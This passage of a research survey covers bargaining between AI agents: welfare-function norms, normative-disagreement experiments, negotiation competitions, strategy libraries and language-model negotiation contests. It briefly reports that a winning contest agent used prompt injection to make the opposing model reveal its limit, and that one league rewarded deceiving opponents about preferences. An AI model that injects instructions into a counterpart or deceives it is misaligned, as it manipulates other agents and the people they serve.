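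*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out the conditions that the four rules meet. All four are efficient and impartial, but only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are unaffected by the units of each player's payoffs. For example, tripling the second player's payoffs changes the two agreements to (4, 3) and (2, 6). The utilitarian rule then switches from B to S, while the Nash rule still selects the fair coin.

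A different weakness of the Nash rule is that improving the available outcomes can leave one player worse off, which never happens under the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a designer who picks one of these objectives for a learning agent is choosing an axiom as well as an optimiser.

"Gain" here means gain over the disagreement payoff, which is what a player gets without an agreement. In the table above, that payoff is 0 for both players. Suppose a mismatch pays the first player 1 instead. The Nash rule then moves to *p* = 3/4, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to 4/7 and the egalitarian rule to 1/3, while the utilitarian rule stays at B. Three of the four recommendations change, even though the first player never receives that point if the two agree.

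Welfare functions rule out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for the remaining conflicts, in which agents follow different but reasonable rules.

### Four environments

They then tested whether learning methods that produce cooperation in dilemmas also produce it in bargaining. One method was LOLA, which accounts for how its opponent is about to learn. The other was amTFT(*w*), a generalised Tit For Tat based on work by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. amTFT first learns a pair of strategies that maximises a chosen welfare function *w*, along with a punishment strategy. In play it follows its half of the pair and switches to punishment when it detects a defection.

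| Environment | Temptation to defect | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| IPD | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric game of B and S | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. Any coin is worth 1, but a player loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. The bargaining version has two kinds of coin. The players can take a cooperation coin only by reaching it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a disagreement coin. The players maximise their total payoff by always taking cooperation coins, but it is fairer to let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then.

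For amTFT the researchers used the utilitarian rule and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total. They scored agents in self-play and in cross-play, where the agents had trained separately. Their normalised score is

max over *w* in *W* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(disagreement)] / [best possible *w* − *w*(disagreement)],

where *W* is the set of welfare functions in the experiment. An outcome gets full marks if it is the best one under any rule in the set.

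In the IPD and the Coin Game, separately trained agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the repeated game of B and S some of its runs settled on one agreement and some on another. Players trained together did well, but players from different pairs often failed to match.

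The clean split between the two groups is partly due to selection. The researchers discarded utilitarian runs of the B and S game that had settled on the egalitarian outcome. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian strategies, so they labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian", and mixing the two groups did little extra damage. The best evidence for a sharp drop in that game therefore comes from amTFT.

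### Agents that can change norms

An amTFT(*w*) agent cannot adjust when its partner follows a different welfare function, and it sometimes mistakes the difference for defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues address this with amTFT(*W*), which gives the agent a set of welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following a different function from the one it is using, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as defection.

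Suppose two such agents in the B and S game both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Each picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, and picks again after a mismatch. They match with probability 1/2 each time, so they waste one round on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no rule in common.

The table gives the normalised scores from the bargaining Coin Game. Rows are one player's set of norms and columns are the other's.

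| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs scored 0.12 and 0.92, a difference that averages hide. The likely reason is that the cooperation coin favours the row player. A favoured utilitarian punishes a partner who takes disagreement coins, and an inequity-averse partner will take them. When the norms are reversed, each player is willing to accept the arrangement that suits the other, so they have no conflict. Normative disagreement seems to do most of its harm when each side holds the norm that benefits it, which is presumably the usual case when people choose norms for their own agents.

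Flexibility has a price. Return to the asymmetric game of B and S and compare an agent that insists on its own favourite with a flexible one that tries both moves until something works. These are the average payoffs per round in a long match, ignoring the opening:

| | Second player insists on S | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First player is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

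Each player does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists. Redesigning the agents has therefore only replaced the original disagreement with another bargaining problem, over how stubborn each agent should be.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design escapes this completely. Suppose the first player follows its part of an equilibrium at B and the second follows its part of an equilibrium at S. The second player's strategy belongs to an equilibrium that pays the first player 2, so the first player can earn at most 2 against it. For the same reason, the second player can earn at most 1. An agent that reliably does better than this against other norms is no longer playing its part of an equilibrium, and some opponent can exploit it. They state the bound for any two norms, but the argument holds only if each player has the norm it prefers.

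### What later work adds

Studies since 2021 mostly support these findings. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), one type of simulated player fared like the Determined strategy, getting its preferred outcome against every learning agent and nothing against its own type. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a related result from a negotiation game. Agents trained to maximise the pair's combined reward did well against one another, but agents trained only for their own reward exploited them.

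Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, asked whether it helps to know that one's partners are sensible. They studied repeated games with private payoffs, in populations where each member does nearly as well as the best fixed reply to its partner's average play, and any two members reach an outcome about as good as some efficient equilibrium. An outsider can still fail to cooperate with such a population, because the members may rely on arbitrary conventions, such as a handshake that signals what each one wants. The outsider can do much better after watching members play one another. It imitates them until play reaches an efficient outcome, then commits to that outcome so that a sensible partner has no reason to leave it.

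An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite in the concert game and never learned to take turns, even with a partner that alternated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages between players improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma, but that GPT-4o coordinated better without them in the concert game, though that game was run fewer times.

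Newer models do better, at least with their own copies. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each of thirteen models that it was playing a copy of itself, then had the copies play once without communicating. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the concert game, and the small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Two copies can succeed here through a shared habit, such as always letting the first player get its preferred outcome, but that habit doesn't help with a model that has a different one.

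Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found just this kind of clash in a game where the players' interests are identical. One player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light, and the other guesses for a joint gain or loss of 10 points. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a joint score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro decided that a lit lamp meant cat, GPT-5.2 that it meant dog, and each judged its own choice to be the usual or natural one. When all the models received a shared written statement of coordination principles, they consistently chose to reveal the animal. Players in a bargaining problem would find it harder to agree on such a statement, because each principle favours somebody.

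The most encouraging result comes from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which tested repeated games with payoffs that the agents had to learn. Near the end of 200 rounds of the concert game, agents using its reasoning method followed a cooperative path 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for agents using the basic method. But the prompt specified which path to follow, and that is what agents disagree about in a bargaining problem.

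Another approach reduces the damage without settling that question. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) let players submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. This guarantees the players certain minimum payoffs even if they never agree on a particular improvement.

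### Who fills the library decides the winner

Suppose a library for the asymmetric game contains only stubborn programs. A share *q* of them insist on B and the rest insist on S. In the first role, an agent that insists on B averages 4*q* points a round and one that insists on S averages 2(1 − *q*). They tie when 4*q* = 2(1 − *q*), or *q* = 1/3. In the second role, they average *q* and 2(1 − *q*) respectively, and tie at *q* = 2/3.

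These are the averages over both roles:

| Agent | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Always S | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Own favourite (B in the first role, S in the second) | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Flexible | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.40 |

Each of the three stubborn agents beats the other two in one column, even though none of them gets better at bargaining from one column to the next. Rankings in the IPD also depend on which strategies are entered, but a curator who adds Always Defect isn't taking a side on what a good outcome is. Adding a program that insists on B to a bargaining library favors the utilitarian answer.

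The flexible agent wins every column because giving in scores best against a library of stubborn programs. Now suppose a share *f* of the opponents are flexible and the rest insist on their own favourite. Averaged over the two roles, an agent that insists on its favourite scores 3*f* and a flexible agent scores 1.5 + 0.75*f*, so insisting is better once *f* passes 2/3. The curator can therefore make either kind of agent win by changing *f*, without including any unreasonable opponents.

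### What the library has to specify

The library needs several games because no single game can distinguish all the norms. In the asymmetric game with disagreement payoffs of 0, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both pick the fair coin, so agents following either rule look the same. Raising the first player's disagreement payoff to 1 separates them. The library should also include pure coordination and symmetric games, because an agent that fails there has a problem other than normative disagreement. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduces a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, also argues that tests of cooperation should contain bargaining problems.

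The IPD is symmetric, so Axelrod-Python never needed to distinguish the two players' roles. In the asymmetric game, the first player's best agreement is worth 4 and the second's is worth 2, so every agent has to play every opponent in both roles. Agapiou and colleagues added explicit roles to Melting Pot because its first version fully supported only symmetric games. Affonso also ran the concert game in both roles, but had only three fixed opponents for it, compared with thirteen for the prisoner's dilemma.

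*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers usually leave the disagreement payoffs (what players get if they fail to agree) implicit. When players take turns making offers, losses from delay matter too. In the standard model, if a pie shrinks to a fraction δ of its size after each rejected offer, the player who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of it. That is 67 per cent when δ is 0.5 and 53 per cent when δ is 0.9. An agent's share can therefore depend more on the order of play than on its skill.

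Both methods in the 2021 experiments need to know the other player's rewards, so they would have to be changed before they could enter a library with private payoffs. In the original version of the negotiation game used in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, each agent knows only how much it values the items itself. The paper made these values public because its method uses the opponent's value function and would otherwise have had an unfair advantage. In a test with a supplier and a purchaser, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found exploitation when one side knew much more than the other, and found that a moderate gap could make the market fail.

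A bargaining library should cover more norms than the four rules above, because real negotiators often follow none of them. Clifton cites experiments in which people reached agreements that differ from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the resource-sharing game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two language-model agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse outcome than the players could have reached. A library should therefore include programs that split everything equally. Ethical theories are another source of variety. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives agents opposed theories drawn from philosophical texts, then has them divide resources in a task where no division satisfies every theory.

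The library should label each program with its norm, how readily it gives way and any signals it uses. It should also report scores for each group, so that readers can see how a different mix of programs would have changed the results. Loftin and colleagues' result suggests also publishing records of the programs playing one another, which would give a newcomer a fair chance to learn their conventions.

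Bargaining needs its own score, since neither a cooperation rate nor IPD results can serve as one. Affonso found that the share a model demanded in bargaining had little to do with how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Total payoff is also unsuitable, because using it assumes that the utilitarian answer is the right one.

The normalised score of Stastny and colleagues avoids choosing one norm, but it depends on which norms are in *W*. If *W* contains only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the fair coin in the asymmetric game scores 0.9, because its total is 4.5 out of a possible 5. Adding the Nash rule raises its score to 1. The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that always gets its way from one that always gives in.

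Reporting several numbers is safer than reporting one. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) rates each deal between a buyer and a seller by the total surplus and, separately, by the product of the two shares. It counts a deal as fair if the product is at least 0.20, which means the smaller share is at least 28 per cent when the deal wastes nothing. In its 160 tasks, language models reached agreements easily but had difficulty reaching ones that were both efficient and fair.

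*Fairness over Equality* (2026) deals with payoffs that differ by role. Methods that reward equality can penalise a fully cooperative agent just because its role has higher payoffs. The paper therefore measures each agent's reward against the range its role allows. This makes it easier to compare agents across roles, but it resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea of equal relative gains, so it isn't neutral either.

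A bargaining library could report the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff and how often the pair failed to agree, for each role and each group of opponents. Readers could then apply whichever welfare function they think is right.

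## Strategy collections for bargaining and other repeated games

Researchers began collecting bargaining programs several years before Axelrod-Python existed, and they now have several hundred. Most come from an annual competition in which two programs negotiate a deal and then move on to other opponents. A single negotiation may involve hundreds of offers, but it is still one game because only the final agreement determines the payoffs. In the IPD, players score in every round, and a player who defects has to face the same opponent in the next round. A bargaining collection is therefore comparable to Axelrod-Python only if the same players meet repeatedly.

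### How the negotiation competition works

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. It began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 in total, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026).

Most of its contests use the alternating-offers protocol, in which two agents take turns making offers until one accepts, one walks away or time runs out.

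The agents negotiate over a "domain", which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) defines as a set of issues, each with several possible values, plus a private set of preferences for each agent. In the classic domains, an agent's utility for a deal is a weighted sum over the issues.

Suppose a seller and a buyer negotiate over price and delivery date. Each issue has three possible values, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the seller and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the buyer. The seller gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3, and the buyer does the reverse. These are five of the nine possible deals:

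| Price | Delivery | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Late | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| High | Middle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Early | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Middle | Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Middle | Early | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Compared with splitting the difference on both issues, both sides do better if each wins the issue it cares about more. An agent doesn't know how much the other side values each issue, so it has to find such trades by watching the offers.

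The organisers have changed how they score agents over the years. The oldest measure is an agent's own average utility. *ChargingBoul* (2025), an account of an entry to the 2022 league, also lists social welfare, the sum of the two agents' utilities. The 2025 league used individual utility and Nash distance, which is how far a deal lies from the one with the highest product of utilities. In the example, the deal with a high price and middle delivery has a Nash distance of 0.38. A seller scored only on its own utility should hold out for that deal, while one scored on social welfare or Nash distance should settle for early delivery. The sum is the utilitarian welfare function and the product is Nash's, so in choosing measures the organisers have already been choosing between norms.

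### A simple strategy that beat the winners

Unlike many entrants, MiCRO, a strategy by the computer scientist Dave de Jonge, doesn't model the opponent's preferences. It ranks every possible deal by its own utility and opens with the best. It moves down to the next deal only if it has made no more distinct offers than it has received, and otherwise repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the next one it would make.

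In the example, two MiCRO players would take turns offering high price and late delivery, low price and early delivery, high price and middle delivery, then middle price and early delivery. The fifth offer is high price and early delivery, which the buyer accepts, so each gets 0.70. Against an opponent that never changes its offer, MiCRO makes one concession and then stops, and the negotiation fails. MiCRO resembles Tit For Tat, with a new offer in place of a cooperative move.

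De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* that MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four editions of the competition. They attribute its success to regularities in the classic domains, which they take as a sign that those domains are too simple. De Jonge could make this comparison only because the old agents were still available to run.

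### Where the old agents are

The competition first ran on the Java platform GENIUS. *Genius*, the paper that introduced the platform, reports that 65 students used it to design 65 agents. TU Delft's *Genius* page still offers the software for download, with a number of agents and domains. The main leagues now run on NegMAS, a newer Python platform that can also run most of the older agents.

| Package | Agents | Where they come from | How they run |
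|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS agents in NegMAS | 196 | 155 from ANAC 2010–2019, 23 from a Delft course, 18 basic | Original Java code, through a bridge |
| negmas-genius-agents | Over 100 | ANAC 2010–2019 | Python translations made with AI |
| negmas-geniusweb-bridge | Over 80 | ANAC 2020–2023, another Delft course, basic agents | Python, including 19 AI translations from Java |
| anl-agents | All 2025 league entries, among others | Automated Negotiation League | Python |
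| scml-agents | Entries since 2019, plus contributions | Supply Chain Management League | Python |

NegMAS's *Available Negotiators* describes many of the 196 agents by repeating their names. The entry for Flinch, for example, reads "Flinch agent", so someone who wants to know how Flinch bargains has to read the code or find the original team's report. *Available Negotiators* also lists BetaOne as a 2018 agent, while NegMAS's page for the translated agents puts it in 2017.

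The translated agents come with 656 tests and a warning that they may not behave like the originals. The maintainers advise anyone who needs exact behaviour to use the Java versions. Because the originals still run, a researcher could play both versions against the same opponents and compare their offers one by one, which nobody can do for the entries to Axelrod's first tournament.

NegMAS keeps the faulty agents from 2020 to 2023 and lists their known faults. One may run for over a minute in some domains, and two may fail to produce a move. This package is also licensed only for non-commercial use.

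NegMAS has its own basic strategies too, and they make useful opponents because their behaviour is easy to predict. Several use a standard formula for how much utility to demand when a fraction *t* of the time has passed. If the agent is willing to go down to zero, the formula is

target = 1 − *t*^(1/*e*).

The number *e* sets how quickly the agent lowers its demand. Halfway through the negotiation, the "Boulware" agent (*e* = 0.2) still demands 0.97, the linear agent (*e* = 1) demands 0.5, and the "Conceder" (*e* = 2) demands only 0.29. A hardliner never lowers its demand. All four ignore the opponent's moves, except to accept a good enough offer.

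### Recent results

In the 2025 Automated Negotiation League, one agent, called the centre, negotiated with several "edge" agents in turn, and the centre's payoff depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario the centre was a job hunter whose payoff was the value of the best offer. In another it was a buyer who wanted a total quantity, such as ten units, from several sellers. Seventeen teams entered and twelve reached the final. The table combines the final results with the qualifying order in ANAC's *ANL 2025*.

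| Agent | Place in qualifying | Place in final | Score as centre | Score as edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 3 | 1 (tied) | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 1 | 1 (tied) | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 11 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

The final score is the average of an agent's scores in the two roles. Centres scored about ten times as much as edges, so comparing agents that had played different roles would make no sense. UFunAtAgent rose from eleventh to third between the two stages, which suggests that a change in the field of competitors can reorder a ranking, although the change in scoring may also have contributed.

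RUFL builds a tree of possible future deals to a fixed depth. SAC Agent uses reinforcement learning to decide how quickly to concede. It ignores possible future deals, which Aydoğan and colleagues regard as a limitation, but it did as well as RUFL.

ANAC's 2026 edition ended in Bremen on 20 August. ANAC reports 102 submissions across the leagues, 78 of which qualified. This time the Automated Negotiation League rewarded agents partly for deceiving their opponents about their preferences. The season leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* is based on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent is first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092 and the organisers' default agent last with 1,245. The leaderboard is not the final ranking, and it includes third-placed Snake, which had broken the naming rules and was not among the 32 teams in the official competition.

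ANAC (2026) promised in its call for entries that the submitted agents would form a repository for other researchers. An agent built to mislead would be a useful opponent in any bargaining test, but an agent that had learned to hide its preferences from such opponents might do badly with an honest partner.

### Repeated dealings in a supply chain

The competition's Supply Chain Management League comes closest to a repeated game. Each agent runs a factory and negotiates with several suppliers or customers at once, day after day. In its OneShot track, goods perish, so one day's profit doesn't depend on the previous day's deals. Instead, partners' reactions to earlier treatment link the days, just as they link the rounds of an IPD match.

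Three agents tied for first place among the new entries in 2025, with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896. CostAverseAgent avoids losses, Rchan estimates the state of the market, and AlmostEqualAgent tries to share the gains evenly to reach agreements quickly. An agent with a fairness norm can therefore compete even when profit is the only measure. The 2024 winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, scored slightly higher than all three, at 1.0915. Before 2025, every finalist since 2020 had beaten the previous year's winner. The organisers could notice this change only because they keep old winners and run them again.

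All these agents are in scml-agents, which installs with one command. SCML accepts new agents through the competition or as code contributions. A single function returns the finalists or winners of any year and track. The maintainers also repair old agents when the platform changes. Until 2023 the league had a separate collusion track, where agents from one team could help one another, as the Southampton programs did in 2004.

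This package is the closest equivalent to Axelrod-Python for repeated bargaining, but it is a poor substitute. Each agent has many partners at once, so a researcher can't easily tell how it treats any one of them. Prices, quantities and penalties all affect an agent's profit. The package has labels for years and tracks but not for norms, and its score doesn't measure how the gains were shared.

### Duopolies, auctions and other games

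Two older contests come from economics. Reinhard Selten, Michael Mitzkewitz and Gerald Uhlich (1997), in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, had people who knew a duopoly game write programs to play it and revise them over three rounds. In each of the game's 20 periods, two firms with different costs chose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose.

Because the firms are unequal, this is a bargaining problem as well as a dilemma. Suppose each firm's profit is its output times a margin, which is 96 minus total output for the first firm and 84 minus total output for the second. These are four possible outcomes:

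| Outcome | Output of each firm | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm cooperates | 36 and 24 | 1,296 | 576 |
| Largest total profit | 48 and 0 | 2,304 | 0 |
| Equal profits, total output of 45 | 19.5 and 25.5 | 994.5 | 994.5 |
| Both cut output by a fifth | 28.8 and 19.2 | 1,382.4 | 691.2 |

The second firm would refuse the outputs that maximize total profit, and the first would refuse those that equalize profits, because each would earn more without cooperating. Both would gain if each cut its output by a fifth, but many other pairs of cuts would also benefit both.

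Most of the final programs made no predictions and didn't try to calculate a best reply. Their programmers used a fairness criterion to pick a target, which Selten and colleagues call an ideal point. The programs rewarded moves towards it and punished moves away from it by similar amounts. If the target is for both firms to cut by a fifth and the second firm goes halfway, from 24 to 21.6, the first firm also goes halfway, from 36 to 32.4. Programs tended to do better the more typical they were of the group.

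This contest fits the previous section's needs better than any other described here, since the same pair meets 20 times and the programs contain their authors' own ideas of fairness. The last finding also calls for caution, because a program with an unusual ideal point may look uncooperative to the others, so success partly measures agreement with the majority. The programs don't seem to be publicly maintained, and anyone who wanted to use them today would probably have to rebuild them from the article.

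In 1990, John Rust, John Miller and Richard Palmer ran a contest at the Santa Fe Institute for programs that trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both call out prices at any time. About thirty programs competed for $10,000. According to their 1994 article on the tournament, the winner was a short program by the economist Todd Kaplan. It waits while others negotiate, then takes the deal when the highest bid and the lowest asking price are close together. It did better than programs that predicted prices or learned from experience. Its success depends on its opponents, because a market of only such programs would have hardly any negotiation for them to exploit. The same traders stay together over several trading periods, but each deals with a group rather than a single partner. Later researchers have mostly written their own versions of Kaplan's program.

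In the Lemonade Stand Game, a contest that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues started around 2010, three sellers each choose one of twelve spots around a circular island in each of 100 rounds. A seller earns the sum of its distances to the neighbours on either side, and the three scores always total 24. If two sellers sit opposite each other, the third earns 6 wherever it sits between them, and the other two share 18. Each player therefore does best as one of the pair, and the players compete to become partners without communicating. The contest has a clear score and repeated play, but its lessons are about choosing a partner, not about dividing what the partners gain.

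*Rationality in Bargaining by Finite Automata* (Bell, 2019) applies Axelrod's approach to bargaining more literally. The players are finite automata that take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which shrinks after every rejection. Each automaton receives the latest offer, the time and the past offers, and either accepts or makes a counter-offer. Some include a version of Tit For Tat, and one plays the theoretical equilibrium.

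Bell ran a round robin, removed some of the entries, ran it again, and then let the survivors compete in an evolutionary simulation. He did this with the pie shrinking to 0.93, 0.95 or 0.97 of its size after each rejection. At 0.95, the equilibrium gives the first player 51.3 per cent, while ten rejections shrink the pie to 60 per cent of its original size, so delay matters much more than going first.

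Bell wrote all the automata himself, and his thesis includes nearly forty pages of their code. This is better documentation than most tournaments have, although a reader would have to copy out the code to run it. Each pair divides only one pie, so even this long exchange of offers is not a repeated game.

In the concert game, the ultimatum game and games where both players demand a share at the same time, the opponents are mostly either small sets that researchers built for a single study or general learning algorithms like MALT's. Affonso's set for the concert game, for example, has three opponents.

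Reusing the IPD strategies would not fill the gap, because the choice of which action to label "cooperate" would determine what counts as fair across the whole library. If "cooperate" means B in the asymmetric concert game, two nice strategies always play B against each other, so the first player gets 4 a round and the second gets 1. If it means S, both players get 2 a round.

### Negotiation contests between language models

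Language models have made large contests much easier to run because entrants can write instructions instead of programs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 100,000 negotiations. The winning agent combined ordinary advice on preparing for a negotiation with methods specific to AI.

One such method was prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains instructions aimed at the other side's model. These instructions might get a language model to reveal its limit, which can't happen with a Tit For Tat program. Axelrod-Python excludes strategies that tamper with their opponents. A library of language-model bargainers would need a similar rule, which is harder to enforce when every move is free text.

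*PieArena* (2026) pairs models with their own copies, with other models and with people. They exchange messages for up to six rounds, and if they don't agree, each gets a private fallback payoff. In some scenarios the negotiators only divide a fixed sum, while in others they can enlarge the total by conceding on one issue in return for gains on another. Play against copies shows how much value a model can create with a partner like itself, and play against others shows how much of that value it can claim. The two should be scored separately for the same reason that self-play and cross-play should be in the IPD.

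De Avila-Armenta and colleagues made the best direct comparison between language models and written strategies in November 2026, when they put nine programs into a simulated freight market. The programs' methods included hand-written rules, search, optimisation, imitation of a stronger agent, and reinforcement learning. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, for at most twelve turns, and a matching procedure then decided which agreed deals went ahead. The procedure favoured low prices for shippers and high prices for carriers, so an agent could negotiate a good price and still lose the business to a rival.

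The researchers ran a balanced market, then made one side scarce by leaving out two of its nine programs, in all 36 possible ways. One reinforcement learner, trained only on isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62 to 16 per cent. A second learner, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91 per cent of the time but made less money than all eight rivals on the shippers' side in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between its inputs in training and in the tournament.

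They also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the models lost 32 by a statistically significant margin and won none. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of the twelve participants on the shippers' side, though the difference wasn't significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match only 2.5 per cent of the time, because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit on the team's single-GPU workstation. All nine were small enough to run on that machine, so the result doesn't apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

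The scoring affects the carriers' results because half of the prices that the rules allow give a carrier a lower score than no deal. On a route with an average price of $2,000, a carrier may agree to anything from $1,850 to $2,150, and its score is the price minus $2,000. A carrier that agrees to $1,900 therefore scores −100, while one that finds no customer scores 0. All nine programs stayed fixed during the tournament and received no record of earlier negotiations, so this was not a repeated game either.

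*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiation among five language-model parties. In its main set of twenty scenarios, two parties bargain hard, two are more flexible and one is hostile. Each party keeps its role throughout. Each scenario has 8 to 10 packages that all four honest parties could accept. On one issue, the two hard bargainers want different options, neither acceptable to everyone, and a third option is the compromise.

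Assigning roles in this way is a good start on labelling opponents by how readily they give way. But the designers also wrote the compromise into the scenario, so it is clear what a reasonable party should do. Stastny and colleagues were interested in the harder case, where there are several possible compromises and each favours one of the parties.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) generates games that vary in size and in how much the parties' interests conflict, and adds cases from climate negotiations. No method performed best across all of them. The paper concludes that apparent success depends partly on assumptions built into the evaluation, as the random fields showed for the IPD.

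### How they compare with Axelrod-Python

| Collection | Does the same pair meet repeatedly? | State of the code | Documentation of strategies | Norms | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod-Python | Yes | Maintained, with tests for each strategy | References and descriptions | Hardly an issue in the IPD | Points per round |
| GENIUS agents in NegMAS | Rarely | Runs through a Java bridge; translations have tests | Often just a name and a year | Not labelled | Own utility, sometimes with a joint measure |
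| scml-agents | Yes, among many partners | Maintained | Team reports for many agents | Not labelled | Profit |
| Selten and colleagues' duopoly | Yes, 20 periods | No maintained version | Analysis in the article | Authors' own fairness targets | Profit |
| Santa Fe auction | In a group | Mostly later rewrites | Analysis in the articles | None | Trading profit |
| Bell's automata | No | Printed in the thesis | Full code | A range of attitudes | Share of the pie |
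| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' market | No | Built for one study | Formulas in the paper | None | Margin or profit |

None of the bargaining collections does well in every column. The two with the best code have no labels for norms, and the one with the most interesting norms is from 1997 and has no maintained code. No library of strategies for repeated bargaining between two players has become a common reference the way Axelrod-Python has for the IPD. Somebody may well have a small collection online that other researchers haven't noticed, but it can't provide common opponents unless they use it.

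### Whether to build one

A programmer could build a repeated bargaining tournament on NegMAS, which already has a protocol, domains and a tournament system, by adding a loop that lets the same two agents negotiate fifty times and remember what happened. Most of the strategies would have to be new, because an agent written for a single negotiation treats the fiftieth like the first.

The case for writing such collections is strongest for researchers who train learning agents. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls for environments in which cooperative abilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", including ones where the players' interests partly conflict. A shared collection would also let these researchers test new agents against past winners, as the negotiation competition already does.

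One objection to a standard set of opponents is that it would turn one idea of fairness into the correct answer. Suppose a library has programs that respond to offers of a share of 100 points. A fraction *s* of them reject anything below 50, and the rest accept 20 or more. An agent that offers 50 always keeps 50, while one that offers 20 keeps 80 if the responder accepts, for an average of 80(1 − *s*). Offering half is therefore better when *s* is above 3/8. If four in ten programs reject offers below 50, agents trained on the library learn to split equally, and if only three in ten do, they learn to make low offers. The curator's choice of programs would thus determine what agents learn to offer, even if the library has no explicit rule about fairness.

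The effect could also spread beyond the agents trained on a bargaining library. If the library became famous, it would end up in the training text of language models, as accounts of Tit For Tat have.

The problem would remain without a shared library, because every study already chooses its opponents, and with them a norm, usually without saying so. A shared library would at least let others see and change that choice. The objection does apply in full to a single overall score, which would reward agents for agreeing with whichever group of programs was largest. Separate scores for each group avoid this, but they don't give people a single ranking to quote.

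The curator also doesn't have to invent the norms, since entrants can choose their own, as Selten and colleagues' entrants did. An open call for a repeated bargaining game, with entrants from different countries and professions who state what they think a fair outcome is, would probably bring in ideas that no single research group would include. It would miss the norms of people who don't write programs, unless a language model turned their plain descriptions into code, as ChatGPT-4o did for Willis and colleagues' IPD strategies.
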